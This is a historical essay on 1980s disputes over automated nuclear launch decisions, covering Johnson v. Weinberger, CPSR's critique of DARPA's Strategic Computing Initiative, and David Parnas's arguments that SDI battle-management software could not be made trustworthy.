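A lawyer, Claudia Brisson, represented Johnson when three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard his appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. The Ninth Circuit's transcript, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), does not usually show which judge was speaking. Brisson began with the false alarms in Hart and Goldwater's report, which Johnson had attached to his complaint, but a judge soon asked her to turn to *Baker v. Carr*.

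The judges asked Brisson what she wanted them to do. One wondered whether the order would be directed at Congress, or would stop the executive from carrying out "what is now only a discussion". Brisson wanted only a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional. Johnson would rely on officials' public statements and would not try to prove what orders the missile crews had. If the court granted the declaration, members of the armed forces might later testify in a separate suit for an injunction. This modest request avoided a fight over military secrets, but it required the court to rule on procedures that nobody had described to it.

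A judge then said to Brisson that the complaint was not alleging that the capability existed. "Oh, we are," she replied, but when pressed she repeated the complaint's wording, that its use was "openly threatened and certainly possible". The judge said that anything was possible and asked for something more concrete. Brisson eventually accepted that the complaint might need amending, but maintained that the equipment was already there and that the rest was a matter of procedures and orders.

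She was right about the equipment. Satellites had made launch under attack more robust from the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, and the option was in the war plan. William Odom, the military aide in the story about Brzezinski's night-time telephone calls, had advised cancelling it, but nobody followed his advice. The documents showing this were classified, so Johnson could not cite them. On a motion to dismiss, judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true, so a plain statement that the capability existed would have been enough at this stage, but the complaint's wording was too vague to benefit from that rule.

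### What Congress could and could not cure

A judge asked whether Congress could fix the constitutional problem with launch on warning. Brisson answered that it could fix only half the problem. If Congress approved the policy, nobody could complain that the president had taken its power to declare war. But the Constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president, and she argued that a president who left the decision to a computer would lose the ability to exercise discretion. In her view, Congress could not make that delegation lawful.

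Her answer separated two claims that the complaint had combined, one about Congress and one about the president's discretion. The first has little to do with computers, because a president who personally ordered a nuclear attack after a week's thought would also be going to war without a declaration. *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First*, an August 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, used the same reasoning against the policy that let a president use nuclear weapons first to defend NATO. Only the second claim depends on a machine, or a subordinate, making the decision.

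A government lawyer could reply that a president who sets up launch on warning hasn't delegated the decision, because ordering missiles to fire when sensors report certain evidence is itself a decision, as laying a minefield is for a general. One of the judges came close to this view while restating Johnson's theory. The judge suggested that if nobody could intervene later, then by putting the capability into operation the president had decided, without Congress, to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred. This view strengthens the claim about Congress, because it identifies when the president should have asked for approval, but weakens the claim about delegation, because it means the president made the decision.

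Johnson's side could answer that command means judging an attack as it happens, including whether it is real and whether retaliation still serves any purpose. Nobody can make that judgment in advance for unforeseen circumstances, as the moonrise of 1960 showed. This is the better argument when the decision is as grave as a nuclear launch. But armies depend on standing orders and could not function if every advance order were forbidden. Johnson would therefore have needed a reason to treat nuclear launch as an exception, and the complaint did not give one.

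Brisson also limited the case to peacetime. When a judge asked whether she would object to launch on warning once a war had begun, she said no. This limit fits the claim about Congress but is hard to reconcile with the claim about discretion, since the president also commands the armed forces in wartime, and a computer would have no more right to that power then. She also exempted missiles built to intercept other missiles, so the suit did not challenge the Strategic Defense Initiative.

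### "Very limited in time for everyone"

John Penrose, the government's lawyer, did not defend the policy. He told the judges that the issue was whether a court should consider the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that black Americans could not be citizens. He argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the other two branches, so the complaint failed the first test in *Baker v. Carr*.

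A judge questioned this argument, pointing out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which made the case a constitutional question rather than a political one. Penrose answered that presidents may commit forces to limited conflicts without a declaration. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be a limited action, he said he thought it would be limited in time, and was told, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

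Penrose also argued that Congress must have approved the capability because it was paying for it, but a judge told him that an appropriation is not approval. Brisson had said that judges in the Vietnam cases treated funding as a sign of consent, so the government's argument had some precedent. Penrose made his largest concession when a judge asked whether courts could ever decide that a president had gone to war unlawfully. He agreed that they could, given the right facts. From then on the government was asking the judges not to use a power they had, which is a weaker position than saying they had none.

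### Bombers over American soil

One of the judges, who was more sympathetic to the government, imagined a fleet of foreign bombers over American territory in about 1940, at a time of great tension. The judge asked whether the Constitution required the president to convene Congress before sending up fighters or striking the bombers' airfield. Penrose said it did not, and applied the same reasoning to a submarine off Washington whose missile would land in three minutes. He argued that under Johnson's theory, the Constitution would forbid Congress and the president to build even a capability that might make an enemy hesitate.

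The judge thought that such technology "would be a powerful deterrent from shooting in the first place", but added that the matter might be beyond a judge's capability, which was a reason to call it a political question. The judge also dismissed the concern about computer errors on the grounds that every machine is fallible, including the automobile.

The bomber example is a good answer to the claim about Congress. If a president may repel an attack without a declaration of war, the speed of modern missiles strengthens the case for acting alone. The example does not answer the delegation claim, because in it someone has already identified the aircraft as bombers and a president gives the order. Johnson feared that nobody would do either. The comparison with cars is weaker still, since a driver can usually brake and a car crash does not start a war.

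Deterrence deserves more weight. If an enemy holds back because the United States might launch its missiles before they can be destroyed, giving up that capability could increase the danger of war that Johnson sued to reduce. He could reply that the Constitution has no exception for useful policies. But he had cited the risk of war in his complaint, and a judge who had to consider accidents could hardly ignore the possibility of an attack.

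### The second suit

Johnson did not get the declaration he sought. In 1986 he filed another complaint, which corrected some of the faults that the hearing before the three judges had exposed in his first.

| | First suit, 1984 | Second suit, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the launch | An electronically generated warning | A valid warning of Soviet missiles in flight |
| What the launch does not wait for | Conclusive confirmation that hostilities have begun | Unequivocal confirmation that a Soviet missile has exploded and injured the United States or its allies |
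| Whether the capability exists | "Openly threatened and certainly possible" | The defense secretary is operating it now |
| Who gains the president's power | A computer | Subordinates |
| District court | Dismissed as a political question, July 1984 | Dismissed as a political question, April 1987 |

The lack of time for competent judgment was already part of the first complaint. In the second, by Borning's account, it became the reason the president's powers had passed unlawfully to subordinates. This was a more realistic description of a system in which officers, not computers, turned the keys. It also made the delegation argument more familiar, since lawyers have long argued about what an official may delegate to a subordinate but had little experience with delegation to machines. The new definition was also clearer because it used the first explosion as the dividing line.

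Johnson added a Fifth Amendment claim, arguing that launch on warning threatened his life and property. The amendment bars the government from taking either without due process of law. The district court again found that the case raised a political question, and Johnson appealed, represented by two San Francisco lawyers.

### A danger that everyone shares

The appeal ended in June 1988 on a different ground. In the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988), three other judges held unanimously that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must show a personal injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. This requirement is separate from the political question doctrine, which limits the issues a court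 may decide.

Johnson argued that the increased threat of nuclear retaliation was an injury. He relied on a case in which the Supreme Court had let opponents of nuclear power sue. The judges replied that those plaintiffs had shown immediate harm to their surroundings, while any effect launch on warning had on Johnson was speculative. He also shared the danger with everybody else, and the judges thought complaints of that kind belonged with the elected branches.

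The judges gave his profession no weight, writing that his "professional insight into the operation of LOW [launch on warning] is irrelevant." CPSR had based its public case on the idea that people who understand computers deserve a hearing about them. In court, such people can be valuable witnesses, but only after someone with a personal injury has brought a case to trial.

Three months earlier, the same court had found that opponents of radio towers for a network that would carry military messages during a nuclear war did have standing. ELR's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), a summary in an environmental law reporter, explains that they had alleged specific harm to members who lived in or used the affected areas. They still lost, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building the towers.

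The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether Johnson's challenge raised a political question, which was the district court's reason for dismissing the case. It also did not consider whether launch on warning takes a power from Congress or transfers one from the president to anyone else. No judge in either suit ruled on whether a computer may lawfully make the decision. The government never had to tell a court how its missile crews would receive their orders or how long the president would have.

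A missile officer facing punishment for refusing to take part might have had the personal stake that Johnson lacked. But the officer would still have faced the political question doctrine, under which the two members of Congress had already lost in the Greenham case.

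## The campaign against the Strategic Computing Initiative

In its campaign against the Strategic Computing Initiative, CPSR could quote a published plan, whereas Clifford Johnson's lawyers had to rely on officials' hints about how much of a launch decision a machine would make. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had issued the plan in October 1983. It described a situation in which people would probably have to depend almost entirely on machines.

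### A new generation of military computers

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes a programme that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason, and intended to develop the chips, machines and artificial intelligence (AI) software together. Three military applications would give researchers specific goals. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply a large set of rules taken from human specialists.

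| Application | What it would do | Computing DARPA thought it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cross up to 50 km of country on a route it planned itself, at up to 60 km/h, and report what it found | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second; 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's associate | Watch over the aircraft, take spoken commands and advise on tactics | Several thousand rules for the basic flight systems alone, at perhaps 100 times existing speeds |
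| Naval battle management system | Infer the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and write the orders for the one chosen | 20,000 rules; 10 billion instructions a second |

By DARPA's figures, existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle's vision alone needed a machine at least 250 times as fast as the most powerful conventional computers, which carried out 30 to 40 million instructions a second. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

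DARPA's main complaint about military computers was that they were too rigid, and it gave an example from a recent conflict. One side had a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. Pilots on the other side, which had the same radar, began approaching in groups of four and splitting in four directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept tracking the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The correction was simple, but programmers had to write it back home and send it to the radars, which took several days. DARPA expected expert systems to adapt more easily because people could change their rules quickly.

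The example is better evidence for the problem than for DARPA's solution. An expert system would also have lost the aircraft the first time if its programmers had not thought of a four-way split, and someone would still have had to work out why and write a new rule. Saving a few days would matter a great deal in a war that lasts for weeks, but it would not help in a nuclear attack that is over in half an hour.

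In two of the three applications, DARPA left the main decisions to people. The pilot's associate would do routine chores so that the pilot could think about tactics, although it could also start some actions by prior arrangement. The battle management system would make recommendations to the commander, who would choose. Weizenbaum doubted that this distinction would hold during an air attack. He thought a commander would hardly hesitate if the computer reported a missile two minutes away and suggested which button to push.

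On page 4 of its plan, DARPA wrote that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war and the rules for opening fire changed. Its most extreme example was the planned defence against nuclear missiles, which it was not yet proposing to build. DARPA wrote that this defence would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely, and that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Later in the plan, it listed missile defence among the further uses of its battle management technology.

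### From faster battles to better computers

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman responded to the plan on CPSR's behalf. One version of their assessment appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984, and *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted another from the ACM's monthly journal. They opposed relying on automated decisions in critical military situations because they thought DARPA hoped for reliability where "there may simply be no way to achieve it". They accepted that AI was an important technology and did not object to military projects as such or to research on chips and AI.

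The Initiative's critics began with three trends in warfare. Weapons had become more powerful, so a mistake could do more harm. Planning had moved further from execution in time and distance, so commanders depended on large, indirect systems to carry out their intentions. The pace had also quickened, so a mistake could spread before anyone could stop it. New technology had caused all three trends, and together they had left two countries able to destroy each other in less than an hour.

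Few people at the Pentagon would have disputed this. DARPA had also written about faster weapons and growing unpredictability, but it concluded that the country needed better computers. In Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's plain-English version of its reasoning, faster battles make commanders rely on computers, but existing computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so commanders have to rely on people. DARPA then reasoned that people cannot cope with the complexity without help from computers, so the country needs new and more powerful ones.

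This reasoning goes from computers to people and back to computers, and it shows only that commanders need something, not that anyone can build it. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA did give reasons for optimism, chiefly recent progress in expert systems, so its case depended on whether an expert system could cope with the unexpected.

The three authors also found it ironic that DARPA was offering computers as a solution to problems that computers had helped to create. If one side responds to faster weapons with faster computers, the other side has a reason to do the same, and both have less time to decide. A defender of the plan could argue that the United States would be worse off if it alone stopped. That argument is good for fighter aircraft, because a slower air force loses, but much weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a country with submarines safe at sea gains little from deciding sooner.

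### Fallen trees and flat tyres

DARPA counted common sense among the kinds of knowledge that expert systems could now capture. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that these systems had less of it than a small child. They pointed out that when you give a friend directions to your house, you do not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. You rely on your friend to deal with them, using experience that neither of you could have listed beforehand and that people rarely notice they are using. An expert system has only the knowledge its designers thought to include, so it may react bizarrely to events they did not foresee.

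Smith had made a similar argument about the false alarm caused by the rising moon. The argument applies even more strongly in battle, because an enemy looks for moves the designers did not foresee, as the pilots who fooled the radar did.

The authors also tried to explain why officials expected so much from AI. In the 1950s many people believed fully automatic translation would arrive soon, but thirty years later it still had not. The authors blamed naivety, optimism and a habit of exaggerating in research proposals. They also noticed that researchers who fail to give a machine "understanding" tend to redefine the word to fit what the machine can do, while outsiders still take it in its ordinary sense.

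The *Bulletin* version called this limit on reliability fundamental and argued against using computers to make decisions that could have devastating consequences. It did not claim that people would do much better. People had caught the false alarms because they had enough time, and faster weapons were taking that time away. If neither people nor machines can decide reliably within a few minutes, the best remedy is to avoid having to decide so quickly. The article therefore called the danger "a profoundly human political problem" and the search for a technological solution futile.

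The assessment's argument is stronger than the usual one about reliability, because it would hold even if computers were proven to make fewer mistakes than officers. But it also gives no reason to prefer the officer. A government that had already decided to build a missile defence could accept everything in the assessment and still choose the computer as the less bad of two unreliable options. CPSR's members would have said that the government should not put itself in the position of having to choose.

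The assessment also left out a complaint that CPSR's members made elsewhere. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that critics called the planned vehicles "killer robots". The critics expected the unarmed reconnaissance vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules for opening fire and how it would recognise women and children in its path. They objected to the killing as well as to the lack of a person in control. Better engineering might have enabled the vehicle to recognise women and children, but it could not have resolved their other objections.

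### R2-D2 for president

The assessment quoted a Los Angeles Times report on an April 1984 Senate hearing as evidence that officials had too much faith in computers. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee with George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed the Strategic Defense Initiative. They discussed lasers in space that would hit Soviet missiles during the first minutes of flight, before the missiles released their warheads. The witnesses acknowledged that the White House might not have time to decide, and that a computer might have to.

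Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, because at least it would always be on line. He asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process, and Keyworth replied, "I certainly haven't." Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware worried that an error might provoke a real Soviet attack, and asked the panel to assume that the president himself made a mistake. Cooper interrupted that they might have the technology "so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden said Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

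Ornstein, Smith and Suchman inferred from Cooper's remark that he believed computers could take over critical decisions and correct human judgement. In Roland and Shiman's account, however, Cooper did not think the Strategic Defense Initiative could work, and feared that it would take money from better programmes. He later said that he had "dumped" as much of DARPA's missile defence research as he could on the new organisation to get rid of it. At the hearing he was trying to be loyal. He dismissed the senators' questions as hypothetical, grew irritated and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival.

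The remark is therefore poor evidence of what Cooper believed, and Keyworth may have been joking too. It matters more that, before the jokes, senior officials had conceded to a Senate committee that a computer might have to decide when to fire, as DARPA had written on page 4.

The hearing was about missile defence, which the public often confused with Strategic Computing. The two programmes had similar names, started in the same year and were both connected with DARPA, so some critics suspected that one was a way to hide part of the other's cost. A separate dispute developed over whether anyone could write the software for a missile defence.

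### Help for people with too much to read

Cooper made a more careful case to the House Armed Services Committee in March 1984. Newman (1984) sent a trade paper's report of this testimony to a mailing list on artificial intelligence, under the title *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. Cooper said that computers that could reason would help assess a military situation and predict the results of proposed actions. The commander and staff could then concentrate on larger strategic questions instead of managing a flood of information.

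DARPA's best argument was that computers could help people make decisions under pressure. Its plan described pilots who had to make life-or-death decisions from more data than they could take in, using dozens of switches and knobs. A pilot in that position exercises little judgement, and a machine that did the routine work could give the pilot more time to think. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted this part of the plan but did not distinguish this kind of help from a machine that makes the decision. Their argument applies strongly to an automatic missile defence and much less to a cockpit assistant that reports an engine fault.

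Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at Xerox PARC, where CPSR had begun, assessed the programme for the ACM's journal in July 1985. His *Strategic computing at DARPA* concluded that it was ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and troubled by problems of definition, but "basically sound". CPSR had not objected to the research itself, and someone could think the research was sound and still refuse to let its products fire weapons, so the two positions conflict less directly than they might seem to.

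Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett were less favourable than Stefik. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had played a key part in developing the SAGE air defence system. Roland and Shiman report that both dissented when the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984. They doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA thought. Everett wanted the military to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. Brooks feared that a generation of the brightest young scientists would waste their time on problems nobody could yet solve. Their dissent shows that people could doubt DARPA's claims without sympathising with the peace movement.

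Most researchers welcomed the programme, mainly because it brought new money. DARPA funded Strategic Computing on top of its existing computing budget, so nobody had to lose a grant to pay for it. At a 1985 conference, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for the next five years in which Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. People were already calling this an "AI Winter", though he did not think it very likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but enough successes to keep the government interested, and said that the agency was still funding its basic AI research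 at the same level.

A DARPA representative told Roger Schank of Yale that the agency had more money for scientific research than there were scientists to spend it on. New scientists could not be trained quickly, and Schank feared that the money was drawing existing ones into building products. Basic research could therefore lose many of its best people even if its budget was not cut.

### The worry about who would steer

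When Newman posted Cooper's testimony, he raised a different concern. He wrote that defenders of military funding had always said the Pentagon and civilian industry shared the same goals, but Cooper was now describing machines intended specifically for critical military applications. The list's moderator answered that earlier military research, such as work on image understanding, also had military goals and was still useful to industry. He thought the only change was that the Pentagon now spoke more boldly about its own importance.

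The moderator addressed whether civilians would benefit from the research, but not who would choose the research questions. That choice mattered more as the military's share of federal research and development spending grew from 49 percent in 1979 to 70 percent in the 1985 budget. DARPA had traditionally spent only about 10 percent of its budget on computer science, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), but so much of the field depended on that money that DARPA's priorities could easily become the field's.

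Weizenbaum thought AI research had turned away from studying human thought. In the early days, he recalled, researchers asked chess masters how they chose a move and tried to program the answer, hoping to learn something about the mind. As computers grew faster, the researchers discovered tricks that won games without teaching them anything about how people think. He believed that a sponsor who wanted something for a weapons system within ten years had now pushed the whole field toward such methods.

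In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky, a computer specialist in Seattle, describes his chapter on the programme in the 1987 book *Computers in Battle*. He explained how DARPA had helped to launch American computer science by paying for general research, and argued that this formerly benevolent sponsor had become "militant and politicized". He accused computer scientists who defended the programme of rationalisation and evasion. This seems unfair to Stefik, who found real faults in the programme. It better fits the researchers who were content to have the money and left DARPA to worry about its promises.

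### What DARPA got for a billion dollars

DARPA spent about an extra $1 billion on computer research through the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, although it had some remarkable technical successes.

The autonomous land vehicle, built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta, could follow roads. In 1987 it also crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at around 3 km/h. DARPA had wanted it to travel 50 kilometres at up to 60 km/h. Engineers tested the pilot's associate in flight simulators, but it never entered service as planned. The naval work led to an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii that helped staff choose a replacement when a ship broke down. Staff had time to reject its advice, so it was very different from the automation that CPSR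 had warned against.

The hardware research did better. DARPA supported computers with many processors working in parallel, such as the Connection Machine, made by the start-up Thinking Machines. By the early 1990s the agency had dropped the weaker parts of the programme and continued the stronger ones as "high performance computing". Scientific "grand challenges" replaced machine intelligence as the goal.

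Roland and Shiman trace much of the trouble to how DARPA sold the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to build up the technology and see what became possible. Cooper insisted on the three applications because generals and members of Congress would not pay for chips. The engineers then had to start designing vehicles and cockpit assistants before the technology for them existed. Stefik's complaint about overscheduling was sound, because a July 1983 draft had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which cannot be scheduled.

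Changes in management made this worse. Cooper and Kahn left in 1985, and five people in turn ran DARPA's main computing office between 1983 and the autumn of 1993. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in November 1987, sharply cut AI funding because he did not think the field was ready. McDermott's worst-case scenario had partly come true, close to the date he had named.

In their account of the programme's early years, Roland and Shiman do not credit the critics with slowing it. Congress approved the first money in December 1983, a year before the CPSR assessment appeared. Many members were worried about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers. Cooper said he used this fear "unabashedly", although he had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind. Concern about Strategic Computing then subsided as the programme and the Strategic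 Defense Initiative diverged. CPSR's opposition even improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon, because officers who heard about robot war machines liked the idea.

*Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the two historians for giving no plain verdict on the programme as a whole. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether small increments of progress were worth so much public money. The programme's record supports the critics' technical judgement of expert systems. But DARPA lost interest in the machines because they did not work well enough, so nobody had to decide whether machines that did work well enough should be allowed to make critical decisions.

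### The assessment and the AI of 2026

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were right that nobody could write common sense down as a set of rules, but their conclusion that computers would therefore lack it no longer holds. Engineers stopped trying to list what people know and instead trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text and images. An AI system in 2026 can give sensible advice about situations no programmer described to it, such as a fallen tree or a flat tyre. Automatic translation, which the three cited as an unfulfilled promise, is now routine, and driverless taxis carry passengers through American cities. Engineers achieved this by pursuing performance without much regard for how people think, the approach Weizenbaum had deplored.

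The campaigners also held that any computer system can respond appropriately only in a limited range of situations. This is still true, although the range is now very wide and people have limits too. A system's limits have also become harder to identify. DARPA had praised expert systems because they could explain their reasoning and were not "black boxes" to their users. An officer in 1985 could at least have asked a programmer whether the rules covered a particular situation, such as radar echoes from the moon. A neural network has no list of rules to read, and researchers can only partly explain why it gives a particular answer.

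Progress in AI has not affected the three trends, except perhaps to speed up the last. It also has not resolved McCracken's old objection that nobody can test a missile defence under real conditions.

The claim that reliable decisions may be impossible for anyone has also held up, because intelligence cannot make up for missing evidence. Suppose that the readings on the warning screens are 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. In quiet times, an officer might put the odds that a given alert is real at 1 to 100,000 before looking at the readings. Afterwards the odds are

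1/100,000 × 1,000 = 1/100,

which is about a 1 percent chance of an attack. In a grave crisis the officer might start from odds of 1 to 100. The same readings then make the odds 10 to 1, a chance of about 91 percent.

A more intelligent machine could do better than the officer only by finding something in the readings that the officer had missed, and the sensors limit how much there is to find. The rest of the answer depends on how likely an attack seemed before the readings arrived, which is a judgement about what another government intends.

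## The dispute over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative

In a speech in March 1983, seven months before DARPA issued its plan for Strategic Computing, President Reagan called on scientists to develop a missile defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). The Strategic Defense Initiative formally began in January 1984. According to Physics Today, it took over about $1 billion worth of missile defence work already under way at national laboratories and military contractors.

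Computers would have to run the defence once it began firing. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the programme, wrote that the software would have to detect an attack, work out where it came from and where it was heading, and track every missile. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a sensor and a weapon, aim the weapons and check whether each shot had worked. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes a 1985 estimate from the journal *Science* that this might take 100 million lines of error-free code.

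### Several minutes to hit a missile

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge, appointed a panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, to work out how computers could manage such a battle. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), divides an intercontinental missile's flight into phases.

| Phase | How long it lasts | What the defence has to hit |
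|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | One large, fragile missile, very easy to see |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About ten warheads from each missile, perhaps hidden among decoys |
| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | The warheads, which separate from light decoys on entering the atmosphere |

The boost phase is the best time to shoot, because one hit destroys about ten warheads before any decoys appear. But the weapons have to be in orbit already, and most will be out of range. The panel assumed a weapon could reach about 2,000 kilometres, so each platform would cover 2.5 percent of the earth's surface. Even if the Soviet Union launched from an area 1,000 kilometres by 2,000, only about a tenth of the platforms could fire during boost.

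Nobody could direct that battle by hand. A person could at most decide whether to let the weapons fire, and the panel wanted people to keep that decision. Parnas thought they would probably have enough time to make it. But the decision would have to come within a few minutes of the first sign of a launch, and officers had needed three to six minutes to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Faster-burning rockets would leave even less time. CPSR's training material for speakers, which Finn and DuPont quote, described the planned defence as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly.

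A false alarm would do less direct harm under the Strategic Defense Initiative than under launch on warning. Most of the proposed weapons could not damage anything on the ground, and one panel member argued that the worst a runaway system could do was hit a non-hostile launch or a satellite. The exception was a scheme by the physicist Edward Teller that would have used nuclear explosions. A computer that fired at missiles was therefore harder to object to in principle than one that fired at cities, and most of the dispute was about whether the software would work.

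### Eight essays and a resignation

Parnas was an unlikely opponent of a weapons programme. He had been a consultant to the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, and The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the program for the battle computer of the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the Pentagon invited him in May 1985 to join its panel for $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting, thought about the problem and resigned on 28 June, enclosing eight short essays. *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, called him the first scientist hired by the programme's office known to have quit.

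David Parnas wrote that he had never objected to defence work, had done a good deal of it himself, and had nothing to add to the political debate. He based his conclusions on features of this project. His opponents therefore could not dismiss him as a peace campaigner.

The essays begin by explaining why software fails more often than other engineered products. Continuous mathematics describes most traditional machines, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. An engineer who has tested a beam under two loads knows roughly how it will behave under any load between them. In software, changing a single condition can send a program down a completely different path. Computer hardware also switches between separate states, but it repeats a few small circuits many times, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Large programs have too little repetition to be tested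 this way.

A program whose behaviour depends on just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations to test. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Programmers can reduce the problem by building a program from small, separate pieces, but Parnas did not think better technology would ever remove it.

Parnas argued that much software becomes good enough to use through trial and error. Companies release a program once their testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers, and users then find many of the rest. Military software becomes dependable in the same way. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. In a nuclear war, nobody would have time to find an error, let alone correct it.

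### An enemy who writes half the specification

The specification was a worse problem. Programmers writing software to aim weapons have to make assumptions about the targets to decide how often the computer should read a sensor and what it should ignore as noise. The Soviet Union would choose the targets a missile defence had to hit, and it could change some of them on the day of the attack. Brian Cantwell Smith had already argued that a proof cannot show whether a specification fits the world, using the false alarm set off by the moon, which happened without any attempt at deception.

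The attacker would also be destroying parts of the defence while the system was running. Engineers can write programs that keep working when equipment breaks, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where people could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the computers had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

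Like McCracken in 1969, Parnas pointed out that nobody could test the system realistically before it was needed. He added that no large software system had ever gone into service without such tests. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still turned up in combat. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The United States would therefore have to keep relying on nuclear weapons, a reliance Reagan wanted to end.

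### Three proposed rescues

Major Simon Worden of the programme's office thought that no human programmer could write the software. In a remark that Neumann reprinted in his RISKS forum, Worden said he expected artificial intelligence to write it and that the debugging "would have to be AI too".

Parnas had little respect for the expert systems of the time. Their builders added another rule whenever the program failed on a new case, so no one could predict when it would fail next. Missile defence also had no human specialists whose rules the builders could copy. He asked whether anyone could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads.

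"Automatic programming" was an older hope. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who later chaired the ACM's first committee on social responsibility, wrote a paper asking whether it was feasible. He meant a machine that would punch the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. By Parnas's account, people had since used the phrase for any programming language slightly more convenient than the current one. Someone still had to describe what the program should do, and could make mistakes in the description.

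The third hope was to prove the software correct. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. He knew of no way to prove that a program would work after an enemy had destroyed an unknown part of its hardware.

Parnas also had evidence about the best software methods then available, several of which he had helped invent. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild the software of an existing system to show that academic ideas worked in practice. Everyone expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. It had shown that careful methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built something similar before. Nobody had built anything like the battle-management software needed for the defence Reagan wanted. Parnas wrote that he could not build it even with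 all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas was too pessimistic about the tools. Computers now write long programs from plain descriptions and check proofs far larger than any he had seen, and neural networks can learn to recognise objects without an expert to supply the rules. For missile defence, however, all of these tools still need information that only the enemy could provide, either a correct specification or recordings of the decoys that a real attack would contain.

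### What McCarthy objected to

John McCarthy, who had attacked Weizenbaum's book nine years earlier, thought the critics were abusing their profession's name. In a draft letter of 31 July 1985, he accused them of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme (McCarthy, 1985). *Computing for SDI* (1985), another draft from his files, names CPSR along with Parnas and denies that any law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs.

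McCarthy set out the charge more fully on Stanford's electronic bulletin boards in August, and Neumann reprinted the exchange. One critic had said that the programs were impossible "for fundamental computer science reasons". McCarthy replied that no accepted principle of computer science implied that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. He added that researchers might yet find ways to verify such a program by combining simulation with proof. He took no position on whether the defence was feasible, although he hoped it was, and he admitted that he did not know the literature on software engineering. He suspected that his opponents disliked American defence policy and had gone looking for arguments.

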